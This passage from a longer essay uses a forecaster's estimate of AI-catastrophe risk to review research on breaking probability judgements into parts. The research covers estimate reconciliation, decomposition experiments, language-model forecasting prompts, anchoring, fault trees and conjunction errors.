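A change in the product can still be informative. If she overstates the chance of escape by half in both years, both products are too high, but the error cancels when she divides one by the other, so the doubling is genuine. If she instead guesses every stage afresh each year, with new errors, the ratio contains six errors and is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, so a doubling could be entirely noise. Her total should therefore respond more to stages she revised for a reason than to stages where her guess merely came out differently.

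Psychologists Peter Juslin, Håkan Nilsson and Anders Winman questioned in 2009 whether multiplying is worth the trouble when the inputs are noisy. Juslin's *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* (2015) restates their result that when people judge from noisy inputs, such as small samples, adding or averaging the inputs often gives answers as accurate as following probability theory. Averaging reduces the effect of errors in individual inputs, whereas multiplying passes each proportional error on in full.

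Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the overestimation of conjunctive probabilities*, set out one such rule. It estimates the chance that two events both happen as a weighted average of their separate probabilities, with more weight on the smaller. They used a weight of 80% because, in the 2009 simulations, this weight produced the answers that correlated best with the true values, however noisy the inputs were.

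For the forecaster's first two stages, the rule gives 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 50% = 42% in the first year and 56% in the second, while the products are 20% and 40%. It correctly ranks the second year as more dangerous, but both figures are far too high because an average can't be lower than its smallest component. A rule like this could help someone decide which of two risks is greater, but not whether a risk is 5% or 10%.

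People's answers show the same pattern. Nilsson and colleagues had 29 students watch samples of marbles from coloured boxes and then judge the probability of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. With more practice, the correlation between their answers and the true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62, but the answers remained about 17 percentage points too high on average. Real-world experience doesn't seem to remove this kind of error. Juslin describes football bettors with at least ten years' practice who translated bookmakers' odds into probabilities very accurately. When the experimenters added a likely result to an unlikely one, the bettors rated the combination as more probable than the unlikely result alone and would pay more to bet on it.

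This research is a poor defence of the forecaster's 5%. If she had averaged her stages, she would have raised her total along with them and published a figure well above their product, not half of it. The difficulty also seems to lie in multiplying mentally, and she can use a calculator. In *Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* (Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues, 2011), students working without pen and paper struggled to combine probabilities even after instruction, but quickly learned to do it when the same problems were given as logarithms that they only had to add.

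### Reconciling the two estimates

If the direct and recomposed estimates both contain information and errors, the forecaster can combine them instead of choosing one. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare her problem to a surveyor's. Measurements of angles and distances always contain small errors, so they rarely fit the laws of geometry exactly, and the surveyor adjusts them until they do. Lindley and colleagues likewise treat stated probabilities as imperfect measurements of a coherent set of beliefs. To combine two estimates of one probability, the forecaster weights each in inverse proportion to the variance of its errors.

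In one example, a man puts his chance of dying from cancer at 35%. He also puts his chance of ever developing cancer at 40%, and his chance of dying from it if he does at 70%, which together imply 28%. If the errors in his three estimates are independent and the same size in percentage points, the variance of the product is about 0.40² + 0.70² = 0.65 times that of the direct estimate. Averaging the 35% and the 28%, weighted by precision (the inverse of variance), gives 31%, which is about two and a half times as precise as the 35% alone.

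In this example the product is the *more* reliable of the two, although the logarithmic calculation made products less reliable than single estimates. The difference comes from the assumption about errors. If every number is uncertain by the same number of percentage points, multiplying by fractions shrinks the errors. A ten-point error in the forecaster's arrival stage changes her second-year product by only 1.25 points. If every number is uncertain by the same *factor*, the errors accumulate. For the forecaster, with a direct estimate of 5% and a product of 10%, the choice matters a great deal:

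| Assumption about the errors | Weight on the product | Reconciled total |
|---|---|---|
| The same in percentage points for the direct estimate and each stage | 82% | 9.1% |
| The same factor for the direct estimate and each stage | 25% | 5.9% |
| Twice as large on the logarithmic scale for the direct estimate as for each stage | 57% | 7.4% |

The first row averages the percentages and the other two average their logarithms. The first is hard to believe here, because someone who might be off by ten percentage points about the arrival of AI is unlikely to be off by that much about a 5% risk. Lindley and colleagues suggest using log odds for small probabilities. The third row seems the most realistic, since judging a whole catastrophe at once is presumably harder than judging one stage of it. Some experimental evidence also counts against relying too heavily on direct judgement. In *Conditioned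 assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students' decomposed answers to general-knowledge questions were more reliable than their direct ones. All three totals are above 5%, and any other weights would also give a total above 5% unless the product got no weight.

The direct estimate must also be fresh. If the forecaster arrived at 5% before the news, that figure reflects what she believed then. She has to judge the whole event again, with the news in mind, before she can average the result with the estimate from her new stages.

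Reconciliation changes the components as well as the total. In another example, Lindley and colleagues imagine someone who directly estimates a 70% chance of an American energy crisis within ten years. This person also gives a 50% chance to a breakthrough in solar energy, and puts the chance of a crisis at 50% with the breakthrough and 80% without it. Together, these component estimates imply a 65% chance of a crisis. The reconciled total is 67%. The two conditional estimates rise to 52% and 82%, and the probability of the breakthrough falls to 49%. In the second row of the table, the forecaster's stages would fall from 80%, 50% and 25% to 67%, 42% and 21%. If she were sure of the 80%, only the other two would change, falling to 39.7% and 19.8%, and the total would be 6.3%.

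The forecaster still has to decide how reliable each number is. Lindley and colleagues asked one person for a range around each of his estimates and gave less weight to those with wide ranges. They admit that errors may be correlated, because people consider many of the same factors when judging a whole and its parts. With moderate correlations, the reconciled figure in the energy example was still 67%, but it was only 50% more precise than the direct estimate, instead of three times as precise. A forecaster whose direct and recomposed estimates agree should therefore be only a little more confident than if she had made only one.

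Averaging also reduces only random errors, and people's errors are only partly random. *The Bayesian Sampler* reports experiments in which people judged the probability of each of two events, of both happening, and of at least one happening. The sum of the first two probabilities should equal the sum of the last two. The difference between the sums averaged zero across many pairs of events, but for individual pairs it deviated from zero in predictable ways. Weighting by reliability would not remove such errors.

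Someone reading another person's forecasts can do more than average them. Lindley and colleagues imagine a meteorologist who always gives a 60% chance of rain before wet days and 40% before dry ones. A listener who knows this and hears 60% can be certain of rain. But learning the pattern takes a long record of forecasts and outcomes, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

### Reasoning from the total back to the parts

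Reconciliation allows some reasoning backwards, because it adjusts the stages to fit the total. How much of this is justified depends on where the total came from. Suppose a fire insurer estimates that 1% of houses catch fire each year and that 20% of those burn down, which implies that 0.2% of houses burn down. Its claims records show that the true figure is 0.1%. The insurer should trust the records and lower one or both of its stage estimates. It can't tell from the records alone which estimate was wrong, but if the 1% matches the fire brigade's logs, the 20% must come down to 10%. This inference is sound because the claims records don't depend on the insurer's estimates of the stages.

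The forecaster's 5% has no such support if she got it by multiplying last year's stage estimates. If she used it to cut this year's estimate for deaths from 25% to 12.5%, she would be overruling estimates that reflect the news with older ones that don't. That is circular, and taking the 5% from a published median without knowing the evidence behind it would be little better. If she later cited her low estimate for deaths as a reason to believe the total, she would be counting the same 5% twice.

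She might separately argue for a low number on the grounds that none of the many powerful technologies people have invented has yet killed a tenth of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that no past case is similar enough to count. Even if she is right, this record concerns what happens once a technology exists. It bears on escape and deaths together, which she put at 40% × 25% = 10% in the first year, and not on whether AI that outperforms people will arrive by 2050. She could use it to justify keeping that 10% rather than raising it to 12.5%, but with arrival at 80%, her total would still rise to 8%.

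To keep the total at 5%, she needs evidence about the whole event that already takes the news into account. Some could come from forecasters who have a good record on comparable questions, have followed the same developments and have never seen her numbers. If they put the risk at 5% and she remained sure of her 80% for AI arriving, she could divide the first by the second and infer a 6.25% probability of escape followed by deaths once AI arrives. She would need further evidence to know whether that means 25% for each stage or, say, 50% for escape and 12.5% for deaths after an escape.

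## Experiments on whether breaking down a judgement makes it more accurate

The forecaster could choose more easily between her 5% and her 10% if she knew which method is usually more accurate. Psychologists have been comparing the two methods since the 1970s. Splitting a problem into parts often makes people's estimates of large, unfamiliar quantities much more accurate. The gains are smaller and less reliable for the probability of a single event, and few experiments have tested anything like her chain of stages.

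### Estimating quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 business students questions such as how many rolls of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students in each class answered directly. The others estimated the country's population, average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the rolls each Polaroid owner used and the share of the film that was colour. Their answers were then combined arithmetically into a total.

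The true figure was 51 million. In the first group of students, the median direct answer was wrong by a factor of 21 and the median decomposed answer by a factor of 2.1. Armstrong and colleagues made 13 comparisons across five quantities and three groups. Decomposed answers were significantly more accurate in nine and less accurate in one. Decomposition helped most with the quantities students knew least about.

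Some of that gain may come from thinking longer, since six questions take more time than one. Armstrong and colleagues told their third group to use the full fifteen minutes whichever version they had. In that group, decomposition cut the median error for film only from a factor of 5.1 to 2.7. The wording and order of the questions also differed between groups, so time may not explain the whole difference.

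MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, looked for the conditions under which decomposition fails. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities, either as a whole or in parts. The table shows seven of the ten, with the typical factor by which people missed the true value.

| Quantity | True value | Error of direct estimates | Error of decomposed estimates |
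|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the United States, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

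Decomposition improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, and reduced it for three of the four smaller ones. For the large quantities, the median improvement was about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as about twentyfold, but 20 is the median difference between the error factors with and without decomposition, rather than their ratio.

They expected decomposition to work when the total is hard to judge, the parts are easier to judge, and the errors in the parts aren't mostly in the same direction. The question about Argentine immigrants failed the second condition because people's estimates of each part varied as widely as their estimates of the total, so splitting the question meant making several hard guesses instead of one. The Polaroid question met this condition better, because most students roughly knew the country's population and the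 size of a typical family.

The number of parts seems to matter less than their familiarity. In the 1975 experiment, students who estimated the American tobacco harvest in parts had to make fourteen guesses, including how many pouches of pipe tobacco make a pound. Of these students, 20% missed the true figure by a factor of ten or more, compared with 64% of those who guessed the total directly. But Armstrong and colleagues had chosen the parts for them. In a small side test, eleven students who devised their own parts did slightly worse than eleven who received ready-made parts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

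Decision analysts often want a range instead of a single best guess, such as a 90% chance that the answer lies between 20 and 80 million. Someone is well calibrated if the truth falls inside their 90% ranges about 90% of the time. In *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), Henrion, Fischer and Mullin tested whether decomposition improves such probability distributions and found no dependable gain. However, in *The Use of Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables*, published the same year, Hora, Dodd and Hora found that decomposed estimates were better calibrated.

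### Estimating the probability of a single event

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) ran the experiment closest to the forecaster's own problem, reported in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound events made up of simpler ones, and compared direct forecasts of the compound events with forecasts recomposed from the probability of one event and the conditional probability of another. The recomposed forecasts were no better calibrated, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. People's direct forecasts of compound events were also about as good as their forecasts of simple ones, which undermines the usual reason for splitting a problem, that the whole is harder to judge than its parts.

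*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports two experiments in which a different kind of split did better. Graduate business students judged how likely answers to 32 general-knowledge questions were to be correct, either directly or by way of a related event. When using the related event, they estimated its probability, then the probability of the answer if the event happened and if it didn't. The experimenters combined these estimates as a weighted average, the same method used to combine scenario estimates. The results were more accurate than direct estimates, and more reliable when students took the questionnaire again.

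Averaging explains much of this. Suppose a student thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right if a related fact is true and 50% likely if it is false, and gives the fact a 50% chance of being true. The combined estimate is 60%. If each of the three numbers is typically off by ten percentage points, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate is typically off by only about seven. Averaging also led to fewer overly extreme answers, which are a common fault on quiz questions.

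A chain of stages doesn't involve this averaging, so the experiment supports splitting the future into slow and rapid AI progress more than it supports splitting a catastrophe into the AI's arrival, its escape and the resulting deaths.

The pseudonymous writer niplav reached a similar view in *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*. Forecasters often recommend multiplying conditional probabilities, so niplav looked for evidence that it works. The main source was a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little research on decomposition from the previous 25 years and only a few studies with a control group that forecast holistically. Most of the successes they list involved time series, where people estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. As niplav points out, this is quite unlike multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no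 events. Niplav also cites arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern that multiplication reliably gives totals that are too low. If they are right, the forecaster's total should be above 10%, which makes her 5% harder to defend.

The 2006 survey also repeats a warning from Goodwin and Wright that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole, or when answering so many questions tires people. The Argentine immigrants illustrate the problem of unfamiliar parts. Fatigue is plausible but harder to demonstrate, because none of these experiments varied it separately. MacGregor and Armstrong did, though, have to give people who worked in parts half as many problems because time was limited.

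Two readers of niplav's review raised further objections. One thought that any gain might come from the extra effort, as it may have in 1975. The other suggested that working through somebody else's sub-questions could take time a forecaster would have spent on sub-questions suited to her own way of thinking.

### How the parts are combined

Even good component estimates can give a bad total if the rule for combining them is wrong. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) report an experiment they ran with 96 people in April 2019. The questions were whether, in the next thirty days, Theresa May would call an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Participants first estimated the probability directly. They then estimated how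 high a chance of success the person would need in order to act, and what that chance actually was.

Gomez and colleagues tried four rules for turning these two numbers into a forecast. Suppose a participant thinks May would need a 60% chance of winning to call an election and has a 40% chance. The first rule assumes that she maximises her expected benefit, so it gives a 0% probability that she calls one. The second divides the 40% by the sum of the two numbers, which gives 40%. The third, borrowed from models of consumer choice, gives 45%, and the fourth depends on how much the participant knows about the subject. The last three rules had lower average Brier penalties than the direct forecasts. The first did worse than the direct forecasts because it produces only forecasts of 0%, 50% or 100%.

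The three successful rules may have beaten the direct forecasts only because they moved answers towards 50%. Under every rule, about half the recomposed forecasts scored worse than a constant answer of 50% would have. When forecasters are this inaccurate, moving their answers towards 50% improves the average score even if it adds no information. The rule that gave 45% can only produce answers between 27% and 73%. Gomez and colleagues noticed that recomposition helped the worst forecasters and harmed the best, as one would expect if the move towards 50% explained the improvement. A stricter test would move the direct forecasts towards 50% by the same amount before comparing them with the recomposed ones. With only three events, luck also has a large effect on the results.

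The most relevant finding is that 69% of participants left their direct probability unchanged when they gave it again after thinking about the parts, although about 64% had given at least one direct answer that conflicted with their own component estimates. When people revised, their Brier penalties fell by 0.05 on average. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so some may have changed their minds slightly without being able to show it. Still, many people seem to keep their original estimate even after working through the parts of a question.

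Intelligence agencies have a method with a worse rule for combining ratings, called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2, but adds up only the negative ratings. A hypothesis with four ratings of 2 and one of −2 therefore loses to a hypothesis with four ratings near zero and one of −1. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* tested the method on fifty British analysts, who estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes. Analysts who had just learned the method were slightly less accurate and less coherent than colleagues who used no particular method.

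### Telling language models to decompose

Language models can answer far more questions than human participants can, which makes small effects easier to detect. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024. Compared with a control prompt that simply asked for a probability, splitting the event into parts raised the Brier score (lower is better) by 0.007, splitting the time period lowered it by 0.008, and making a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from components) raised it by 0.008. None of these changes was statistically significant.

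Asking the models for Bayesian reasoning clearly made their forecasts worse, raising the penalty by 0.03. Their answers were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 under the control, so the prompt made them more confident without making them better informed.

In a follow-up with six models, only one prompt had a significant effect in the main analysis. Superforecasters had written it, and it too made forecasts worse, by 0.023. This prompt required the model to give the odds of an event, then two or three related statements and the odds of the event if each was true, and finally an overall judgement. It did not require the odds of the related statements themselves, so the model could not calculate the overall judgement from its other answers and had to guess.

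These models date from 2024 and answered in a single step from what they had learned in training. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a later test of newer models on 500 questions. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each question, GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The Brier penalty was 0.132 with sub-questions and 0.141 without them. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions scored better 94% of the time. However, Gemini didn't have to combine the sub-forecasts by any rule, and with sub-questions it also had extra research, done two days later, so the gain might have come from more and fresher information.

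In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) present AuditForecast, a system that requires an AI agent to calculate a base probability from a quantitative model and then list other relevant factors, each with a number by which to multiply the odds. For example, a base probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. If one factor doubles the odds and another cuts them by a fifth, the final odds are 0.25 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, or a probability of about 29%. Because multiplying assumes that the factors are independent given the outcome, the agent must merge or drop any that share an underlying cause.

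On questions that resolved in April and May 2026, GPT-5.4 using this method had a penalty of 0.123 on the prediction market Polymarket and 0.087 on Kalshi, another prediction market. An agent that searched for evidence and then chose a number had penalties of 0.134 and 0.103. Both of the method's results beat the probabilities implied by market prices. The method also improved two other models' forecasts, and adding the factors gave better forecasts than the base probability alone in every setting.

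This is the best evidence so far that mechanical decomposition can improve forecasts of single events, but the system also changed how the agent searched and made it run calculations on the data. Many of the questions had a natural starting point. For example, the agent could use past returns to estimate whether a share price would pass a threshold. The gains were smallest for sports, at about 1% on Polymarket and 6% on Kalshi.

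Gains of this size would be hard to detect in people. niplav proposed an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts in under six hours, some decomposed and some not. If their scores varied as much as those of the models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested, 35 forecasts per method would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.11 or more in the Brier penalty. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take around 4,000 forecasts per method, or fewer if both methods were applied to the same questions.

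### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

An organiser can check whether a set of probabilities is coherent before the outcome is known. If coherent forecasters were also more accurate, the organiser could use this check to identify good forecasters early. Wright and colleagues found no close relationship between coherence and accuracy, and concluded that neither is much use for predicting the other.

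Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that this conclusion was premature. A study with 36 participants can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.45 or more. The coherence score also let opposite errors cancel, while the accuracy score counted both. Someone whose probabilities were ten points too high in one set and ten points too low in another could therefore get a perfect coherence score despite being inaccurate. These criticisms don't affect the finding that recomposed forecasts were no better than direct ones.

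Later researchers used coherence to decide how much weight to give each person's answers in a group average. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked 58 undergraduates to give probabilities for four linked statements on each of sixty topics. One set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two men was. The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability that it was one of the two.

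A student who answers 70% for Armstrong, 20% for Aldrin and 80% for either is incoherent, because the first two answers add up to 90%. The nearest coherent answers are about 67%, 17% and 83%, and the distance between the two sets measures how incoherent the student is. Under one formula, this student's answers would get 56% of the weight of a perfectly coherent student's in the average at a moderate setting, and 0.3% at a severe one. In the best cases, Karvetski and colleagues' method was 30% more accurate than a simple average.

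When Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that weighting answers by coherence helped more when students saw the linked statements about sixty questions apart than when they saw them one after another. They explain that when the statements are together, anyone who knows the rule can make the numbers add up. When they are far apart, the people whose numbers still add up are mostly those who know the answers, since correct answers are always coherent. Averaging the adjusted answers with these weights cut the error by up to 21% compared with equal weights.

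The reduction reached 38% in a set of experiments in which 2,858 people read statistics about two species of turtle and worked out missing probabilities. Anyone who applied the rules of probability correctly would get the exact answer, so coherence and accuracy were almost the same thing in this task. But in large groups, severe weighting by coherence sometimes gave most of the influence to four people who answered 50% to everything, which was perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average.

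Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, applied similar weights to nearly half a million estimates that roughly 16,000 people made about the 2008 American presidential election, and significantly improved accuracy. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, found that adjusting people's answers until they were coherent always made the answers more accurate, and that coherent people tended to be more accurate even before the adjustment. But the weights helped less on questions unrelated to those used to set them. Collins and colleagues likewise found that, on general knowledge, a student's coherence on 59 topics did little to predict their accuracy on the sixtieth.

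Coherence can help most when combined with averaging. Among the fifty British analysts, making each person's four probabilities add up to 100% and then averaging them across people reduced the error by 61%.

### A one-off event with no feedback

All these experiments scored people against known answers, and most of the successes relied on something the forecaster lacks. Like the people estimating large quantities, she is very unsure of the total, but nothing in her chain is as familiar as the population of the United States. The arrival stage comes closest, because she can follow measured progress in AI and revise her estimate as new results appear. She has no comparable record for escape and deaths, so splitting the estimate may give her several guesses as hard as the original one, as happened with the Argentine immigrants. AuditForecast would face the same difficulty, because it needs data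 for its base probability.

Splitting a forecast into scenarios transfers better to AI catastrophe, because the averaging that helped the business students doesn't depend on feedback. If the forecaster separately estimates the risk under slow and rapid progress, independent errors in the two estimates will partly cancel, but shared errors will not.

An organiser could also apply coherence weighting to a panel on AI risk, by asking for the stages and the total in surveys several weeks apart and giving more weight to people whose answers agree. The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because spacing out the moon questions worked when some students knew the answer, and nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. A panellist who is certain that AI is harmless and answers 0% to everything would be perfectly coherent and get full weight.

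The forecaster can measure reliability without knowing the outcome, as *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* did, by estimating the stages and the total again after a month without important news. If the product of her stages moves from 10% to 20% while her direct estimate stays near 5%, she has some reason to give the direct estimate more weight. But she may find it easier to remember one published total than three stage estimates, and a total she repeats from memory will appear perfectly reliable.

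## Experiments on anchoring and on how a question is divided

If the forecaster remembers her 5% and asks whether it should now be higher or lower, she is doing the same task that psychologists give people in anchoring experiments. Other experiments show that dividing a question also distorts the answers, so when the estimates for the parts are inconsistent with the overall estimate, the estimates for the parts may be the ones that are wrong.

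### What anchoring experiments establish

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune land on a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

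Anchoring replicates well. In 2014, the Many Labs project put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original experiments had. But its anchors weren't random. The project told some participants that the distance from San Francisco to New York is more than 1,500 miles, and others that it is less than 6,000. Both statements are true, and a sensible person might take either as a hint. The wheel experiment is better evidence that people stay close to a number even when it is uninformative.

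People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman report giving high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, but not far enough. With probabilities, the same habit would give answers that are too high, because each multiplication makes the result smaller. Someone who works out 80% × 50% = 40% and then guesses how much a third stage of 25% should lower it will probably stop above 10%.

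The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later studied starting points that people choose for themselves. Many Americans who don't know when George Washington was first elected president start from 1776, the year of independence, and move forward, but usually not far enough. In 2005, Epley and Gilovich reported that rewards for accuracy and warnings about the bias reduced this error, but not the error people make when an experimenter gives them the starting number. Rewards and warnings may therefore help a forecaster who starts from her own old total more than one who took that total from a published median.

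None of these experiments shows that the forecaster is wrong to stay near 5%. The experimenters knew the wheel's number was worthless, but her 5% summarises what she knew a year ago.

### Other reasons why a number might not move

She may update too slowly. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of an urn in which two thirds of the balls are one colour and one third the other, either red or white. One person draws four red balls and one white, and a second person draws twelve red and eight white. If red and white were equally likely to be the majority at the start, each red ball doubles the odds that most of the balls are red and each white ball halves them, so the correct odds are 8 to 1 for the first person and 16 to 1 for the second. Most people think the first sample is stronger evidence, and their odds are far less extreme than the correct ones. Ward Edwards studied this underreaction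 in the 1960s and called it conservatism. He estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

Conservatism would still move the total, though by too little. If the news warrants a move from 5% to 10%, someone who makes between a fifth and a half of that move, measured in log odds, would end up between 5.8% and 7.1%. She would publish 6% or 7%, and more news of the same kind would push her higher. A generally slow updater would also underreact when judging the stages, but this forecaster raised her arrival estimate from 50% to 80%.

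People don't always underreact, either. In another experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, some people were told that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. With no further information, they correctly put the chance that a random member was an engineer at 70% or 30%, respectively. When they read that the person was a married man of high ability who was popular with his colleagues, which is irrelevant to his job, people given either mix answered 50%. They abandoned a sound starting number, so we can't assume that people are generally reluctant to change their minds.

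A forecaster may also be defending a position. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters discussed existential risks for four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side moved the other much. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely because nobody would soon find out who was right about the distant future. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presented the tournament's results, readers asked why so few people had changed their minds. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics. A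 third described teammates as mostly anonymous usernames, which makes fear of public embarrassment a less likely cause than it would be for someone whose estimate had appeared in newspapers.

Finally, the old estimate may rest on so much evidence that the news barely changes it. If the forecaster had seen 50 disasters in 1,000 comparable cases, one more disaster would raise her estimate from 5.0% to 5.1%. If she had seen one disaster in 20 cases, a second would raise it from 5.0% to 9.5%. A forecaster who claims to have as much evidence as in the first example should be able to name the cases, but AI catastrophe has no comparable cases.

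### Lists of causes

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to set out the ways a system can fail. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published in 1978, in which students saw a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The students estimated how many of every 100 delays due to starting failure came from each branch. The full tree had seven branches, including one labelled "All Other Problems". One group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief.

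Students with the full tree blamed the three causes missing from the shorter tree for 39 of every 100 failures, and "other" for about 8. Students with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47 under "other". They put only about 16 there and spread the remaining 31 or so over the three causes they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

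It might be partly reasonable to give little probability to causes that a fault tree leaves out. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people do this: they may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which problems belong under which heading (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included the important ones (credibility). A reader who sees an expert's list of routes to AI catastrophe might likewise assume, with some justification, that the routes left off are minor.

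How a list is divided also matters when nothing is missing from it. According to the abstract of the 1978 paper *Fault trees*, people thought a branch was more important when it was presented as two branches. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned findings like these into a general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, and the judged probability of a hypothesis is its share of the total:

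judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

"Unpacking" a description into its parts usually increases its support. Suppose that "an AI catastrophe" has 5 units of support and "no AI catastrophe" has 95, which gives a catastrophe a probability of 5%. If the question instead mentions an engineered pandemic (3 units), a loss of control (3 units) and an automated war (2 units), the catastrophe has 8 units and its probability rises to 8 ÷ 103, or 7.8%. Unpacking the alternative lowers the probability of catastrophe. If someone describes the many ways safety work might succeed, and this raises the support for no catastrophe from 95 to 110, the probability of catastrophe falls from 5% to 5 ÷ 115, or 4.3%.

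*Support Theory* predicts that the probabilities people give to two alternatives will add up to 100%, and its experiments confirm this. When people judge three or more parts separately, the sum usually exceeds their probability for the whole. A panel that asks only about catastrophe and no catastrophe could therefore get coherent answers from people whose estimates for five separate causes would add up to more than their estimate for catastrophe. The excess was smaller when people estimated frequencies instead of probabilities, so the panel could reduce it by asking how many of 1,000 similar worlds would end in each kind of catastrophe.

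Overestimating small causes can also inflate the total. In a study that Slovic and colleagues summarise, people estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They generally overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Suppose a forecaster divides a 5% risk among ten causes, which should average 0.5% each. If she takes all ten seriously and never gives a serious cause less than 1%, they will add up to at least 10%.

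When the sum exceeds the direct estimate, either number could be the wrong one. In the fault-tree experiment, the longer list was better because it reminded people of real causes of failure. A longer list of rare causes of death would instead add more overestimates. Slovic and colleagues also point to recombinant DNA research, whose leaders raised the remote risk that newly created organisms might contaminate the outside world. They soon regretted it because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. More discussion made the danger easier to imagine without necessarily providing evidence that it was likely.

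### Chains of stages

When several things all have to happen, people tend to overestimate the probability of the whole. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study by Maya Bar-Hillel, published in 1973, in which people chose which of two events to bet on:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing it each time | 48% |
| Drawing one red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
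| Drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing it each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second, and the second to the third, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the 90% or the 10% and don't adjust enough for the seven draws. They conclude that people overestimate the probability of a chain of events, such as a plan in which every step must succeed, and underestimate the risk of failure in a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, that fails if any one of its essential parts does.

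The probabilities in Bar-Hillel's bets are too close together for the choices to show how large the errors are. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked respondents directly for the probabilities of events made up of three independent parts. Fewer than half consistently judged the whole event to be no more likely than its least likely part, and the respondents as a group greatly overestimated the probability of the whole. Even those who followed that rule tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. This agrees with the marble experiment by Nilsson and colleagues.

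Critics of multiplying stages, such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, worry about the opposite error. They think people are reluctant to call any stage nearly certain, which makes the product too low. The effect could be large in a long chain. If six stages each deserve 95%, their product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 85% gets only 38%.

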